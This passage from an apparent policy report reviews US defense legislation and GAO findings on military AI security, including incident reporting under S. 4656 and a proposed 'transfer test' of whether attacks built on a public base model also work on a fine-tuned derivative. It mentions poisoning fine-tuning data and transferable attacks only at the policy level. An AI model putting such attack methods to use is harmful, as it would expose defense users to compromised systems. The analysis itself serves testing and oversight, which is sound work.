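The memorandum also directs OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for such systems, to write policy on governing AI. The committee's policy could be the most practical place to require disclosure of the base model, because the OMB memoranda don't apply to national security systems.

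### Bills in Congress

The House and Senate have been working on separate versions of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. The House version would set up a program to report and track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The program would cover problems found in testing and purchasing as well as in use. It would be far more useful for tracking the risks of public base weights if each report named the base model.

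The House bill would also speed up security approval for models on the department's shared AI platforms, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The Senate committee's bill would create a department-wide system for deploying AI agents and make the military services follow a more uniform process for managing cybersecurity risk, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

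The House passed its bill on July 22, 2026, eight days after the Senate failed to begin debate on its version. On November 17, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* reported that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill and that the outcome was uncertain. Defense Daily's *Kaine* quotes Senator Tim Kaine as expecting Congress to settle the NDAA and defense spending at the same time.

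Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill, S. 4656, on June 2, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require some AI contractors to report security incidents to the department. It explicitly covers contracts for fine-tuning, but only if the contractor develops or provides a "frontier" model. The defense secretary would decide which models count as frontier and could consider a model's military use as well as its size, so the invented assistant might qualify.

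| Event | Would the contractor have to report it? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals the fine-tuned weights | Yes, within 72 hours |
| Someone poisons the fine-tuning data | Yes, within 72 hours |
| The contractor finds that attacks built on the base work on the assistant | Probably, within 7 days, if the weakness is serious |
| A foreign service downloads the public base | No, because the developer allows anyone to download it |
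| The contractor never tests whether such attacks work | No |

The bill's main weakness, shown in the last row, is that its deadlines start when a contractor discovers a problem, so a contractor that doesn't run a transfer test has nothing to report. A careful contractor could report more problems than a careless one and look worse to its customer.

Under another part of the bill, the military could not deploy AI that supports lethal targeting until a senior official confirmed that the department had tested it, including under "adversarial conditions where feasible". The department would also have to document the system's known limitations and the assumptions behind it. If the analysts' assistant helped recommend targets, the testers would have to write down what they assumed about an attacker, which would make it easier to catch a false assumption that the adversary had never seen the model.

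*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, October 2026) describes legislation with similar aims. The bill would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, so it might not cover a small company that fine-tunes a public model for one command.

### Whether the Pentagon follows its own principles

A GAO review published on October 14, 2026 offers some evidence about whether officials apply the rules they are given, although it concerns the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, not its security rules. The principles, which the department set out in a 2021 memo, call for oversight, verification and continuous monitoring.

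GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Officials who don't know whether a system will be monitored are unlikely to have planned a new transfer test for each update.

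GAO selected the ten projects from more than 300 under way, so the results may not be typical. Some projects were at an early stage, when a team might reasonably not have settled its monitoring plans. The principles were never binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they came from a memo, not a department instruction. Officials might take a contract requirement more seriously.

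The department has also been slow to carry out its responsible AI strategy. It had not completed 29 of the strategy's 64 efforts by April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division in charge had filled only three of its ten positions as of February. Its working council, where different parts of the department share advice, stopped meeting in late 2024 and didn't resume until August 2025. Four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they ran into during the gap.

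The understaffed division belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, whose head must also lead the assessment team under section 1533. The team can draw on people from the military services and other offices, so it may not have the same shortage. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the division's vacancies while the office was restructuring. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the department agreed with GAO's two recommendations, which were to address the staffing needs and to give the council a formal charter. The department hadn't carried out either by October 22, according to KJZZ.

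Lessons from one purchase may not reach the next buyer either. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), GAO urged federal agencies to collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases. If one command found that attacks on a public base model also worked on the derivative it had bought, another command could still buy a derivative of the same base without hearing about the problem.

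Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that moving too slowly on military AI is a greater risk than deploying imperfect systems. That may be a fair objection to reviews that take years, but a transfer test is much quicker. Building enough prompts to compare two bases would take roughly two days of computing at the guided method's speed on Llama 2 7B. Larger models would take longer, and people would still have to check the results, but the test could run alongside the command's other security approvals.
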